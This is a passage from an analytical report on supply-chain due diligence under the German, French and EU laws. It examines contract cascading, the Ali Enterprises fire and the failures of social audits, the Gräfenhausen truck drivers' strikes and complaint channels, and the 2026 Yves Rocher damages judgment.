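This calculation assumes that every link is equally reliable. But the retailer's influence shrinks with each contract, so the chance that a supplier passes the clause on probably shrinks too. If the chances at four successive links were 90, 80, 60 and 40 percent, the clause would reach the farm only 17 percent of the time.

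It also assumes that the links succeed or fail independently. If careful firms tend to choose careful suppliers, failures cluster in the same chains and the clause gets further down them on average. In the extreme case, if one chain in five consisted entirely of careless firms and the rest entirely of careful ones, the clause would reach the farm 80 percent of the time.

Contract clauses also tend to miss the suppliers that matter most. A spinning mill that uses bonded labour is much less likely than other mills to intend to honour what it signs, so 51 percent is too high for those mills. Clauses are even less likely to reach a hidden workshop, because a garment maker that conceals a subcontractor from the retailer is unlikely to give that subcontractor the retailer's code of conduct.

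Finally, a supplier can intend to keep a promise but be unable to. If the price it is paid does not cover legal wages, the clause may reach it unchanged and still have no effect.

### The case for and against cascading

Supporters of cascading can argue that a contract is the only legal hold a company has over its suppliers. A 2020 study for the Commission, quoted by the Responsible Contracting Project, found that contract clauses were among the most frequently used due diligence tools, but that they were hard to enforce and available only where there was a direct contract. Cascading is an attempt to get round that last limit by using the company's contract with its direct supplier to create contracts further down the chain.

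The retailer can also exert influence without a contract clause, by placing its orders earlier, paying more, funding repairs or joining other buyers in pressing the region's mills. But without a clause giving it a right to the information, it has no legal means of making the garment maker name its mills. In Germany, such a right also widens what BAFA can demand from the company that holds it.

Critics object that cascading moves liability down the chain without moving information up. The large company keeps its statutory duties, but a clause can still make the supplier pay for a violation. In December 2024, fair trade groups commenting on the draft model clauses asked for collaboration on due diligence instead of cascading (Fair Trade Advocacy Office, *From cascading contractual obligations to collaborating on due diligence*, 2024).

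One-sided clauses discourage suppliers from reporting problems, and the effect is worse when every firm in the chain imposes them on its own suppliers. Suppose each firm has guaranteed that its suppliers comply, and the spinning mill admits to the fabric mill that it uses bonded labour. The admission puts the fabric mill in breach of its contract with the garment maker, and the garment maker in breach of its contract with the retailer. Each of them would therefore harm itself by passing the news on. The retailer has a signed guarantee but is less likely to hear about the problem than if it had not asked for one.

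This is a strong objection to guarantees, but a weaker one to cascading itself. BusinessEurope reports that companies are often reluctant to guarantee conditions in parts of the chain they do not control, and proposes that they promise "reasonable endeavours" and share information instead. It wants to limit firms' liability, but the change would also remove much of the reason for suppliers to stay silent, because a violation two tiers down would no longer be a breach in itself. However, a supplier could do very little and call it reasonable. A better clause would probably make it a breach to conceal a problem, and give suppliers that report problems time and help to fix them.

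Suppliers would still worry that a buyer who knows their sources will bypass them, though BAFA says this is less of a concern for manufacturers than for traders and importers. Some suppliers have also promised their own suppliers confidentiality. BAFA recommends that buyers explain why they need each piece of information and sign non-disclosure agreements.

The retailer's most useful change may be to its contract with the garment maker. The contract could require the garment maker to ask before passing on an order, and require the retailer to offer a later delivery date or an approved second factory when the garment maker asks. The garment maker would then have less reason to use the workshop in secret.

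## Relying on audits and certificates: the Ali Enterprises fire

A supplier's promise is of little use to a buyer that cannot check whether the supplier keeps it. In the clothing trade, the check is usually a social audit, in which an inspector visits a workplace and compares it with a list of labour and safety standards. The Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, Pakistan, had been through several of these audits and received a certificate for good working conditions about three weeks before a fire killed more than 250 people there on 11 September 2012.

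Ali Enterprises was a direct supplier of KiK, a German discount clothing chain. The audits therefore failed in the first tier, where a buyer has a contract and can send its own staff.

### The fire

KiK said it had bought about 70 percent of the factory's output over five years. According to the *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* by Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour rights groups, campaigners put the share at 90 percent and say KiK did not contradict the figure when they sent the company a draft.

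The timeline draws on a Pakistani federal report about the building. The owners had illegally put in a wooden mezzanine, which burned quickly and blocked the stairs. There was no fire alarm, the two exits on the second floor were permanently locked, and grids covered the windows. Counts of the dead range from 258 to 262, partly because many bodies were unrecognisable and most workers had no formal contract. Police estimated that 1,293 people were inside, but the factory had registered only 268 workers with the social security institution.

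According to Forensic Architecture's *Outsourcing Risk*, researchers at Goldsmiths, University of London, used a computer model of the factory to simulate the smoke and the evacuation. They then changed the model to comply with the law and ran the evacuation again. A few more exits, accessible stairs and clear signs would have saved many lives, according to ECCHR's *The KiK/Pakistan case in Germany*. ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin, commissioned the simulation and supported the lawsuit against KiK, so this is one side's evidence, but it fits the defects described in the federal report.

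Nobody has established who or what started the fire. In 2020, a Pakistani court sentenced two members of the MQM, a political party, to death for setting it, allegedly after a failed extortion attempt. The Supreme Court acquitted both in June 2026, giving them the benefit of the doubt (Dawn, *SC acquits 2 MQM workers in Baldia factory fire case*, 2026), and in October it dismissed the provincial government's request for a review (Abbasi, *SC dismisses Sindh govt's review pleas in Baldia factory fire case*, 2026). The cause has limited bearing on the audits. Even if it was arson, so many people died because they could not get out, and safety inspectors are supposed to check escape routes.

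### What the auditors recorded

KiK commissioned four audits of the factory between 2007 and 2011. Only the first raised concerns about fire safety. KiK said in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent third party had re-audited the factory "until no fire safety findings were left", most recently in December 2011.

The certificate was a separate exercise, which the factory's owners paid for. It was based on SA8000, a standard for decent working conditions, and the work passed through several organisations:

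- Social Accountability International (SAI), a non-profit, wrote the standard but did not inspect factories.
- A related body, SAAS, accredited the firms that issue certificates.
- RINA, an Italian certification firm, had this accreditation and issued the certificate around 20 August 2012.
- RI&CA, a Pakistani firm without the accreditation, carried out the audit for RINA in June and July.

RINA itself never visited the factory, according to Clean Clothes Campaign, which also alleges that RI&CA's auditors never entered the building. The audit report described several safe, accessible emergency routes and enough firefighting equipment. But according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Complaint filed against Italian auditor for ignoring fatal flaws in garment factory*, doors were locked, routes were blocked, and the only available extinguisher did not work.

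RINA (2018) responds that the factory met the standard when it was audited and that conditions changed in the two months before the fire. It has declined to release the audit report, for legal reasons. Such a change could explain the locks, since a manager can lock a gate quickly, but it is hard to believe that the owners also built a mezzanine and barred the windows in those two months. SAI's own investigation found serious shortcomings in the certification, and even fraud.

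The workers could have told the auditors a good deal, but survivors told the *New York Times* that managers had made them lie to auditors and threatened to dismiss them if they refused.

### The claims against KiK and RINA

In March 2015 a survivor and three parents of dead workers sued KiK in Dortmund for 30,000 euros each. Pakistani law applied because the fire happened in Pakistan. The plaintiffs argued that KiK owed the workers a duty of care because it bought most of the factory's output, could have influenced safety there, and included its code of conduct in every order. KiK replied that Ali Enterprises was an independent company. It also cited the reports from audits it had commissioned to supervise the factory as evidence that it had no reason to suspect a danger.

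The court never decided whether this defence worked. In January 2019 it dismissed the claims as too late, according to its press release, *Landgericht Dortmund weist Klage gegen KIK wegen Verjährung ab* (2019). Pakistani law allowed at most two years to sue. KiK had agreed during settlement talks not to rely on the time limit, but Pakistani law does not let the parties waive it, and neither side seems to have known this at the time. The appeal court in Hamm then refused the claimants legal aid, according to Clifford Chance's *The failure of the KiK case* (2019).

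The families received compensation through negotiation instead. KiK agreed to one million dollars in emergency relief in 2012 and to a further 5.15 million in September 2016, in talks facilitated by the ILO. The second agreement came less than two weeks after the Dortmund court accepted jurisdiction and granted legal aid. The lawsuit probably helped, although the talks had already resumed in May under pressure from campaigners and with the German government taking part.

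RINA has paid no compensation. A judge in Genoa closed a criminal investigation in December 2018. She reasoned that RINA had no power to stop an unsafe factory from operating, so it would be hard to show that the certificate had caused the fire. She also saw too little evidence that the manager under investigation knew of the alleged falsification. And because the certificate was voluntary, issuing a wrong one did not count as the crime of making a false statement. Buyers increasingly make certificates a condition of doing business, but on this reasoning a certifier escapes that charge when no law requires the certificate.

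In September 2018, while the criminal investigation was still open, campaigners also complained to Italy's National Contact Point, a government office that mediates disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The OECD reports that the complainants signed the resulting settlement but RINA refused. The office closed the case in December 2020, recommending better checks in risky countries and sectors, as well as a humanitarian gesture without any admission of liability. RINA also refused to let the office publish the conciliator's report, according to the Italian National Contact Point's *Italy* (2020). In a later reply, RINA promised scholarships for Pakistani schoolchildren but declined to apologise.

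### How a social audit works

Brands, trade associations and NGOs modelled the social audit on the financial audit, but made it voluntary and left it to the market, according to Type Investigations' *The factory oversight industry protects profits not people* (2020). A typical audit goes roughly like this:

1. A buyer asks a factory for an audit or a certificate, often as a condition of placing orders.
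2. The buyer or the factory hires an audit firm. Human Rights Watch quotes a finding that in nearly half the cases brands made the factory pay, at 645 to 3,700 dollars per audit.
3. The auditors visit, often on a date the factory knows in advance. They walk through the building, look at a sample of pay and working-time records, and interview some of the workers, usually on site.
4. They list what they found. The factory receives a corrective action plan and, in principle, a follow-up visit.

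A fire safety audit takes one to two auditor days, according to the audit firm UL's own brochure, *Responsible Sourcing Fire Safety Audits* (2016). That is not enough time for an auditor to check records, machinery and exits and also win the trust of frightened workers.

Financial incentives also work against accurate audits. Audit firms compete on price, and a factory that wants a certificate without paying for improvements has a reason to look for a lenient firm, as ECCHR's *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan* argues. According to AsiaGlobal Online, auditors and the brands that hire them seldom face legal consequences for inaccurate results. A supplier that fails an audit may lose its orders, so it has the same reason to hide problems as a supplier under a one-sided contract clause. Human Rights Watch lists the usual methods: coaching workers, keeping a second set of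 books, and hiding children who work there illegally.

### How reliable the results are

In the largest study of falsified records, Sarosh Kuruvilla of Cornell University and a colleague examined 40,458 factory audits in 13 countries. About 45 percent rested on falsified or unreliable information, according to The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*. The share was more than half in China and India, which accounted for 31,652 of the audits. The share in the other 11 countries must therefore have been below about 30 percent, so the 45 percent should not be read as a worldwide rate.

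The unreliable audits reported shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. In one instance, the same audit firm reached very different judgments on the same supplier in the same period. Hours and wages are easy to fake because the evidence is on paper. The Karachi audits were a worse failure because they went wrong on locked exits, which an auditor could have found by trying the doors.

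The other question is what makes auditors report more. Short, Toffel and Hugill, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when:

- one of them had audited the factory before;
- the team had less experience or training;
- the whole team was male;
- the supplier paid for the audit.

The study counts the violations that auditors reported, because the true number is unknown. Some of the differences between audits could therefore reflect real changes in the factories. For example, a factory may improve between two visits by the same auditor. Real changes are a much less plausible explanation for why all-male teams report fewer violations. The practical advice, which costs little to follow, is to rotate and train auditors, send women as well as men, and have the buyer pay. The certification at Ali Enterprises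 went against at least the last of these recommendations, because the buyer did not pay for it.

### Why audits miss the second tier

An audit covers the addresses a supplier provides, and a supplier that is hiding a subcontractor will leave it off the list. An auditor at the hypothetical garment maker could truthfully report that its exits are open while workers in the workshop across town sew the rush order behind locked doors.

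Auditors could find such workshops by comparing what a factory ships with what its workers could make. Suppose the garment maker has 300 sewing workers, each working ten hours a day, and a shirt takes 20 minutes of sewing. It can make at most 9,000 shirts a day. If it ships 12,000, somebody else is sewing the other 3,000. But a standard social audit covers how a factory treats the people in the building, not whether they could have made all the goods. The middleman that Caro and colleagues studied caught unauthorised subcontracting because its inspectors tracked the shirts.

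The same problem has arisen within Europe, in Italian luxury fashion. In 2024 the Milan court placed Italian units of Armani and Dior under judicial administration, in which a court-appointed administrator supervises the company. The court held that they had failed to check properly on contractors whose work was done in workshops that exploited their workers. In July 2025 it did the same to Loro Piana, a cashmere brand whose orders had passed through two firms with no real manufacturing capacity before reaching Chinese-owned workshops in Italy. The court could impose the measure because the brands had failed to supervise their contractors, even if the brands themselves had committed no crime.

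In the Loro Piana case, a visit to the first contractor should have been revealing, because there was hardly anything there to inspect. The lack of sewing machines was a better clue than any policy document, but only if somebody asked who was making the clothes.

Deception can also start below the firm under audit. *Hidden Harm* (2021), a report by Transparentem, a group that investigates clothing supply chains, finds that recruiters may hide abusive practices from the factories they supply with workers, and that auditors then cannot detect them either. At the spinning mill, the workers may be bound by debt to a recruiter. The mill's books might not mention that debt, and an honest manager could give the auditor false information without knowing it.

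### The case for shared audits

Defenders of audits can reply that the alternative is often no inspection. ECCHR, a harsh critic of the audit industry, accepts that commercial firms carry out inspections because state inspectors often lack the resources or political will.

Cost is the main argument for sharing audits. At 645 to 3,700 dollars per audit, a retailer would pay between 0.6 and 3.7 million dollars to audit 1,000 factories once. The retailer in the example could afford that for its first tier, but not for every mill, dye house and farm behind it. If the spinning mill's yarn reaches 50 retailers, one audit could serve all of them and spare the mill 49 visits.

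A shared scheme can also gain access to suppliers that would turn away a single buyer. The spinning mill has no reason to admit an inspector from a retailer it has never dealt with. But if most of the brands at the end of its chain want the same certificate, the fabric mill will start asking for it, and the spinning mill could lose its customers if it refuses. This is the defenders' best argument for shared schemes in the deeper tiers.

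The weakness of a shared audit is that everyone relies on the same visit. If an audit has a 70 percent chance of missing bonded labour, three independent audits would all miss it only 34 percent of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), while a single shared audit would miss it 70 percent of the time. Real audits are not independent, since the same coached workers and false books can fool each team, so sharing raises the chance of missing bonded labour by less than these figures suggest. The added risk is still a reason to spend some of the money saved by sharing on a longer, unannounced visit.

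The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which brands and unions signed after Rana Plaza, is a stronger model of sharing. The brands bound themselves by contract, specialist engineers inspected the buildings, and the programme published the results. This dealt with the secrecy and much of the conflict of interest. But the Accord covered only the factories that brands listed as suppliers, so unlisted workshops were left out too.

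### What an audit is worth under the three laws

None of the three laws lets a company discharge its duty by showing a certificate.

According to the German Act's explanatory memorandum, a company may check its direct suppliers itself, hire an audit firm or use a recognised certification scheme, as long as the checks are independent and appropriate. Hiring somebody else does not release the company from its responsibility. Because the Act imposes only a duty of effort, a recent and thorough audit is useful evidence that the company has met it. The audit loses most of that value once the company has a contrary indication, such as a worker's complaint. A clean audit of the garment maker does not excuse the company from acting on substantiated knowledge of possible violations at the workshop, because the auditors never visited the workshop.

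The French law requires regular assessment of suppliers but does not mention certificates. The Paris court ruled against La Poste's plan even though the company used outside assessors and on-site audits.

The EU Directive, whose duties apply from July 2029, has the most detailed rules on audits and certificates. Under Article 20, companies may use industry initiatives and independent third-party verification to support their due diligence, to the extent that these are appropriate. The verifier must be objective, independent of the company, free from conflicts of interest, competent, and accountable for the quality of its work. The Commission must publish criteria for judging both the initiatives and the verifiers. A company that relied on verification can still be liable, although since Omnibus I its liability depends on national law.

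A certifier chosen and paid by the factory, as RINA was, would have trouble meeting the requirement on conflicts of interest. The rule that buyers pay to verify small and medium-sized suppliers helps, since auditors report fewer violations when the supplier pays. But a buyer that needs the goods may also prefer a clean report, so the rule does not remove every conflict.

Under any of the three laws, the retailer would be in a weak position if it had ordered more shirts than the garment maker could sew, even with a spotless audit of the garment maker. Its own order records would point to a subcontractor, and the audit would not show where the shirts were made.

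## Complaints from deeper tiers: the Gräfenhausen truck drivers' strikes

Auditors visit the workplaces that a supplier lists, so companies usually learn of harm further down the chain from the people it affects. All three laws therefore require companies to run a complaints channel. But the best-known success for workers below tier one began with a strike. In 2023, unpaid truck drivers stopped work twice at Gräfenhausen, a motorway services area south of Frankfurt, and companies that had never hired them eventually paid wages.

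### The two strikes

The drivers came mostly from Uzbekistan and Georgia and drove for the Mazur Group, a Polish haulage business. On paper they were independent contractors, but they rented their trucks from the group, worked only for it and followed its instructions. According to *Exposing Exploitation* (Diekmann 2026), a case study based partly on an interview with the organisation that mediated for the drivers, a large company hired a logistics firm, and the job then passed through subcontractors to the Polish haulier. Because the large company had no contract with the haulier, the haulier was an indirect supplier under the German Act.

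In the spring, about 60 drivers parked their loaded trucks at Gräfenhausen and demanded around 100,000 euros in unpaid wages. Several people arrived in an armoured vehicle, apparently with orders to take the trucks, and the police stopped them. The haulier eventually paid, and the strike ended in late April.

That summer about 150 drivers came back to demand around 500,000 euros from the same haulier. *Sorgfaltspflicht in Transportlieferketten* (Helwing-Hentschel, Franz and Verfürth, 2024) gives lower figures of about 65 drivers for the first strike and about 120 for the second. The Mazur Group told the media that it had paid all salaries on time, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In September about 30 drivers went on hunger strike, and the labour minister called for a special review of the haulier's customers.

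### From freight papers to companies

A truck's cargo and its waybill, the document that travels with a load, can show whose goods the truck is carrying. The Road Transport Due Diligence Foundation used such evidence to trace the chain up to German companies without needing their cooperation. The foundation is union-affiliated, and its head, Edwin Atema, negotiated for the drivers. ETF, the European federation of transport unions, named IKEA, Volkswagen and the logistics firms CH Robinson and Sennder as customers of the Mazur Group.

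BAFA then went through about 1,000 documents, according to Helwing-Hentschel and colleagues, who cite the trade newspaper DVZ. The waybills named 284 companies, and the Act covered 58 of them. It would have covered more a year later, when the employee threshold fell. Slides by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) list 65 companies that BAFA asked for information. Both the 58 and the 65 are second-hand figures, and they may refer to different groups, since BAFA could have found other companies outside the waybills.

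BAFA's president visited the drivers on 25 September, and a deal followed within days. The strike ended on a Friday evening, according to *Luk Maz hat nicht geantwortet auf*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's timeline of news about the haulier. The centre's report is dated 30 September, so that Friday was 29 September. Diekmann's date of 3 October must be too late.

According to Diekmann, the companies that had ordered the transport covered the wages because the haulier still refused to pay, and a church passed on the money. According to the timeline, the drivers received most of what they were owed, and the haulier withdrew his criminal complaints against them. Nobody has published the terms or said which companies paid how much. BAFA had imposed no sanctions under the Act by April 2024.

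### What the drivers' information changed

A German company must act once it has actual indications of a possible violation at an indirect supplier. Few of the haulier's customers probably had such indications before the first strike, because their yearly risk analysis covers only direct suppliers. According to the trade news site trans.info, some said in April that they had not known the haulier was in their supply chain, which may well have been true.

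The drivers and their supporters then gave the companies the information that the law requires before they have to act. Petitions described the drivers' situation and asked the customers for help. Diekmann argues that by the summer the companies could no longer plead ignorance. This is convincing for companies that had heard about the first strike. A company named only in the summer's waybills could still plead ignorance until somebody contacted it.

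It is harder to tell how much the Act itself achieved, because the drivers were holding loaded trucks, the press was covering a hunger strike, and a minister had taken their side. They had also won the first strike without BAFA. The Act probably mattered more in the second, because the haulier may have been insolvent, which could have made a court judgment against it worthless. The Act gave the drivers a reason to turn to companies that could pay.

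Later cases without a strike are better evidence for the complaints channel. Schufft (2026), in *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettengesetz?*, describes a driver who was owed four months' wages. One haulier refused to pay even after the German trade union confederation stepped in, but paid promptly once he complained to its customers. Another driver, from Georgia, received back pay after a large chain of DIY stores became involved. Schufft wrote for Germanwatch and Misereor, which support the Act, and chose examples of it working. These cases show that a complaint can work without a strike, but not how often it does.

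The underlying problem continued in 2025, when drivers in Germany and other European countries struck again. Most of them were Zimbabweans working for a Slovakian haulier, and the client at the top of the chain was again a large German company.

### The complaint rules in the three laws

| | German Act, sections 8 and 9(1) | French law | EU Directive, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In application | Since January 2023 | Since 2017 | From July 2029 |
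| Who may complain | Anyone reporting a risk or violation at the company or at a direct or indirect supplier | Not specified | People affected, or with good reason to expect harm, and their representatives; unions in the chain; experienced environmental groups, for environmental harm |
| Role of unions | No formal role | The company draws up the channel with its unions | Unions may complain, and the company must tell them about the procedure |
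| Protection | Confidentiality and protection from punishment | Not specified | Confidentiality and reasonable measures against retaliation |
| What complainants can ask for | Confirmation of receipt and a discussion of the facts | Not specified | Follow-up, reasons for the decision, and a meeting about severe harm |

Under the German Act, a company must open its complaints channel to people at indirect suppliers from the start, whatever it knows about those suppliers. No other part of the Act reaches as far down the chain without a trigger. A company may run its own channel or join an outside one, and it must check at least once a year whether the channel works. The Act does not say what outcome a complainant can expect. People whose rights a company's breach has violated can also apply to BAFA.

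The French rule is a single line in the list of compulsory measures. It leaves the design of the complaints channel to the company and its unions, although the Paris court faulted La Poste for a channel that went no further than the staff of tier-one suppliers. These unions are at the French company and may know little about a spinning mill in Asia.

Article 14 of the EU Directive has the most detailed complaint rules of the three laws. If a complaint is well founded, the company is treated as having identified the harm, and its duties to prevent or end it apply. A separate channel accepts anonymous reports from anyone with information. In a statement to the Bundestag for ECCHR, *Stellungnahme zum 16. Bericht der Bundesregierung über ihre Menschenrechtspolitik*, Pitz (2026) still considers the complaint rules an improvement on the German Act after the cuts agreed in Omnibus I.

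### How many complaints there are

BAFA received 38 complaints in 2023 and 290 in 2024. Of the 314 cases it handled in 2024, it found 266, or 85 percent, inadmissible, compared with half in 2023. According to Pitz, this shows that people lack information about which companies and violations the Act covers. That is probably part of the explanation, but some complaints may have had nothing to do with supply chains. BAFA has not published enough detail to tell.

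There is also no breakdown of complaints by tier. When members of parliament asked for complaints by subject, country and sector, the government replied only that they concerned various violations and sectors, in Germany and abroad. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Aktueller Stand der Umsetzung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2024), which contains that reply, does divide the first 224 cases by type: 93 formal applications, 55 anonymous tips, 51 tips from people who gave their names, and 25 cases that BAFA had yet to classify.

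Taylor Wessing lists publicly known complaints that led BAFA to question companies. Their subjects include forced labour among Uyghurs in Xinjiang, cobalt from Morocco, and workplace safety on farms in Spain, Ecuador and Costa Rica. Campaigners brought or publicised many of these cases, so the list is weak evidence of what individual workers complain about. There seems to be no overall count of complaints made through companies' own channels.

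Complaints have become more important to BAFA's work. Between January and May 2026 it began 13 checks on its own initiative, all prompted by tips, and indirect suppliers were among the subjects. It gave new routine checks lower priority while the economics ministry worked out a plan for the year. These figures come from another government answer, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Personalausstattung des Bundesamts für Wirtschaft und Ausfuhrkontrolle beim Vollzug des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2026).

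By 25 June 2026, BAFA had received 137 applications that year. It had begun 85 checks in response and finished three. It gave the company official advice in one case, rejected the application as unfounded in another, and discontinued the third check. BAFA's staff shortage may have slowed this work.

### Why few complaints come from far down

Brot für die Welt's *Zwei Jahre Lieferkettengesetz*, a 2025 study written with ECCHR and Misereor, describes a survey of more than 350 textile workers in Karachi. In 2023, workers trained by a local union interviewed them away from their workplaces. More than two thirds earned less than the legal minimum wage. There were signs that all of the factories supplied companies covered by the German Act, but none of the workers knew of a buyer's complaints channel.

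The channels did exist, and the organisations found them online. When the organisations complained on the workers' behalf, some companies replied that they had never bought from the factory, no longer did, or bought only from another of the supplier's sites. The workers could not prove otherwise, so they still did not know where to complain. These factories made goods for large brands, and workers further from the buyer are likely to know even less.

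Most of the channels that the three organisations used were also unavailable in local languages, and complaints had to be in writing, although many of the workers the organisations deal with can barely read. Many workers expected that if they gave their name, they would lose their job and struggle to find another. An anonymous tip is safer, but BAFA does not communicate with anonymous tipsters, so they never learn what happened to their tip.

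Many complaints that do arrive change little. The three organisations saw a real improvement for workers in one of the 13 company complaints the study covered. Gräfenhausen was the only publicly known case in which BAFA had secured an effective remedy for complainants. The organisations represent complainants, want a stricter law and take on hard cases, so the average complaint may fare better. Even so, a worker with a small chance of redress and a serious risk of dismissal has good reason to stay silent.

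The truck drivers avoided several of these problems. They had the freight papers, they acted as a group, and they were in Germany, where unions and journalists could reach them. Diekmann accepts that in many supply chains nobody could trace the buyers without information from the companies.

### Hotlines and binding agreements

Complaints seem to get further when an organisation brings them. From 2023 on, unions in Ecuador and Costa Rica complained with Oxfam to four German supermarket chains about banana plantations. Two of the chains entered negotiations, according to Schufft. A supplier to one then paid wages it had withheld, and a supplier to the other stopped using labour brokers. The other two chains have so far refused to work out effective measures with the people affected, and the complainants have taken their complaint to BAFA.

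This shows the main weakness of a company hotline. The company itself decides whether it is responsible, whether the complaint is justified and what to do about it. The International Accord, which succeeded the Bangladesh Accord and has included Pakistan since 2023, takes much of this decision-making away from the company. Brands sign a contract with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI Global Union, and list the factories they buy from. Workers in those factories can take safety complaints to the programme, which investigates them itself. If a factory refuses to make repairs, the brands must stop buying from it.

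If a brand breaks the contract, the unions can take it to arbitration. They did so twice under the Bangladesh agreement, and both cases ended in settlements, one for 2.3 million dollars. The list of factories also makes it harder for a brand to answer as some companies did in the Karachi case, because it has already stated where it buys.

The Accord has a narrower reach than the German complaints channel, though, because it is mainly about safety and, like its predecessor, leaves out unlisted workshops. A worker at the locked workshop could not use it, but would have a right to use a German retailer's channel. She might know which retailer to contact, because she sews its label into the shirts. She would still need to find the channel, understand its language and trust it with her name.

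A bonded worker at the spinning mill sees only yarn and may not know who buys the shirts made from it. A complaints channel run by a local union or a group of brands for all the region's mills would suit him best, because he would not need to know the buyers to use it. Both the German Act and the EU Directive let companies use a shared procedure like this. The people running it would still have to work out which brands use the mill's yarn, and yarn, unlike a truckload of goods, does not come with a waybill that names the retailer.

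## Who pays for harm at a supplier: the Yves Rocher judgment

A complaint can recover a worker's unpaid wages if the company cooperates. If the company refuses, or if the worker has been injured or has lost their job, a claim for damages may be the only remedy left. On 12 March 2026 the Paris court awarded damages under the French law for the first time. It ordered the parent company of the Yves Rocher cosmetics group to pay six former factory workers in Turkey 8,000 euros each.

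The factory belonged to a subsidiary, and a parent company has far more control over a subsidiary than a buyer has over a supplier. No court appears to have awarded damages under this law for harm at a supplier.

### The dismissals in Gebze

In 2012 Yves Rocher bought 51 percent of two Turkish companies that made and sold Flormar cosmetics. The founder's two sons kept the other 49 percent and continued to run the business. The facts come mainly from the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement rendu le 12 Mars 2026* (2026).

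In January 2018 the Turkish union Petrol-İş began recruiting at the factory in Gebze, near Istanbul. By April, 157 of the 379 workers had joined, enough for official recognition. The subsidiary challenged the recognition in court and dismissed union members, 132 of them by September. Turkey's labour inspectorate concluded that the employer was suppressing the union. In July Yves Rocher sent in auditors, who described how Turkish companies keep unions out, for example by using informers and moving staff between companies so that the union misses the threshold for collective bargaining.

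The subsidiary settled with 126 former employees in March 2019. Three years later the union, the French groups Sherpa and ActionAid France, and 34 former employees sued the parent company in Paris. Another 47 former employees joined them in 2023. Yves Rocher sold the Turkish business in 2024, so the claimants dropped their request for a better vigilance plan and asked only for damages. The women wanted 70,000 euros each and the men 45,000.

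### Why French law applied

Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, the law of the country where the damage occurs normally governs a claim like this. Yves Rocher argued that Turkish law therefore applied and that its two-year time limit had run out. A similar time limit in Pakistani law had ended the KiK lawsuit in Dortmund.

The Regulation makes an exception for rules that a country considers crucial to its political, social or economic order (*lois de police* in French), if the case has a close enough link to that country. Yves Rocher accepted that the link existed, since it is a French company subject to the French law, but argued that the law refers to ordinary rules on fault and so could not be crucial in this sense.

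The court disagreed, mainly because of Parliament's intent. In a 2015 report on the bill, Potier had written that a court would have everything it needed to treat the law as a *loi de police*. The Constitutional Council also accepted in 2017 that companies could be liable under the law for damage abroad. The court described the law's purpose as making French companies behave responsibly in their production chains, so this part of the ruling should help workers at suppliers as much as those at subsidiaries.

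French law gives victims five years to sue from when they knew or should have known the relevant facts. Five claimants joined the case more than five years after their dismissal. The court still accepted their claims as timely because Yves Rocher had published its first two vigilance plans only in June 2020, so nobody could have checked them earlier. A company that publishes its plan on time might not face claims this late.

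### Why only nine claims went ahead

The court refused to hear the claims of 72 of the 81 former employees because they had signed the 2019 settlement, which released the subsidiary that employed them from all claims connected with their employment. The employees argued that the parent company was not a party to the settlement and that the settlement did not cover the parent's own failures. But under French case law, a company that was not a party to such a waiver can still rely on it. The court also found no proof that the parent's failures had caused these employees any harm beyond what the subsidiary had already paid for.

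If a garment maker quickly pays the victims of a fire in return for a general waiver, a French court might treat the waiver as protecting the retailer too, depending largely on its wording. In the Yves Rocher case, both sides had agreed that the court should judge the Turkish settlement under French law, but parties in another case might not.

Six of the nine remaining claimants won. Of the other three, one had already won compensation in Turkey and could not show further harm, and two had supplied their identity cards but no statement about how they lost their jobs.

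### From a gap in the plan to a lost job

The court found Yves Rocher at fault because its plans for 2017 and 2018 analysed risks only at suppliers. The company replied that it had started where it had the least oversight and saw the highest risks, and had added its own operations from 2019. The court accepted that a company may deal with the most serious risks first, but not that it may leave subsidiaries out of the analysis altogether, since the law names them. An outside firm that Yves Rocher hired in 2020 had criticised the same gap.

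Companies more often have the opposite gap, covering their own sites well but little beyond tier one. The court's reasoning would also count against this gap if the law covers the missing suppliers.

The court then had to decide whether a better plan would have prevented the dismissals. It reasoned in four steps:

1. The subsidiary had dismissed the six because they belonged to the union. Their statements matched the findings of the labour inspectorate and of Yves Rocher's own auditors.
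2. Yves Rocher had enough information to see the danger. An audit before the 2012 purchase had warned that Turkish companies tended to avoid unions, and had even named Petrol-İş as the likely one. Reports by the ILO described frequent violations of union rights in Turkey. Emails from April 2018 showed head office worrying that labour costs could rise by 40 percent.
3. Yves Rocher could have intervened. It said itself that it had reacted to the crisis at once, with an action plan and a change of management.
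4. Taking the risk into account would therefore have avoided the harm.

The fourth step is the weakest. *The Yves Rocher Judgment*, by Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen, reports substantial criticism from legal scholars. The court came close to presuming that a deficient plan causes whatever harm follows, and it used what the company did after the crisis as proof of what it could have done before.

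The dates add to these doubts. The subsidiary dismissed one of the six on 23 March 2018, before the emails and possibly before the first plan existed. Yves Rocher attached that plan to its report for a shareholders' meeting on 7 May. The subsidiary dismissed the other five between January and July 2019, after the auditors' visit and the action plan. If the dismissals continued after head office knew about them, an entry in a risk map might not have stopped them. However, a majority owner that can replace the managers can usually stop a policy of dismissing union members. This makes the court's conclusion plausible for a subsidiary, but the same reasoning does not apply to suppliers.

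### What the court awarded

The court awarded each of the six workers 5,000 euros for the violation of their union rights and 3,000 for the loss of their job. That comes to 48,000 euros for the six, although the court's press release, *Jugement du 12 mars 2026 dans l'affaire dite « Yves Rocher »* (2026), can be read as giving them 8,000 in all. Petrol-İş received 40,000 euros, and Sherpa and ActionAid France received one euro each, which was all they had asked for.

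The court did not explain the amounts in detail, according to Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026). It rejected the claims about health, safety and sex discrimination for lack of objective evidence. The company could appeal to the Paris Court of Appeal but had to pay in the meantime. No appeal appears to have become public by late 2026.

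### What a worker at an indirect supplier would have to prove

Under article L.225-102-2 of the Commercial Code, a company that breaches its vigilance duties must compensate for the harm that fulfilling them would have prevented. Suppose a fire breaks out in the sewing workshop, and a worker injured behind the locked exits sues the French retailer in Paris.

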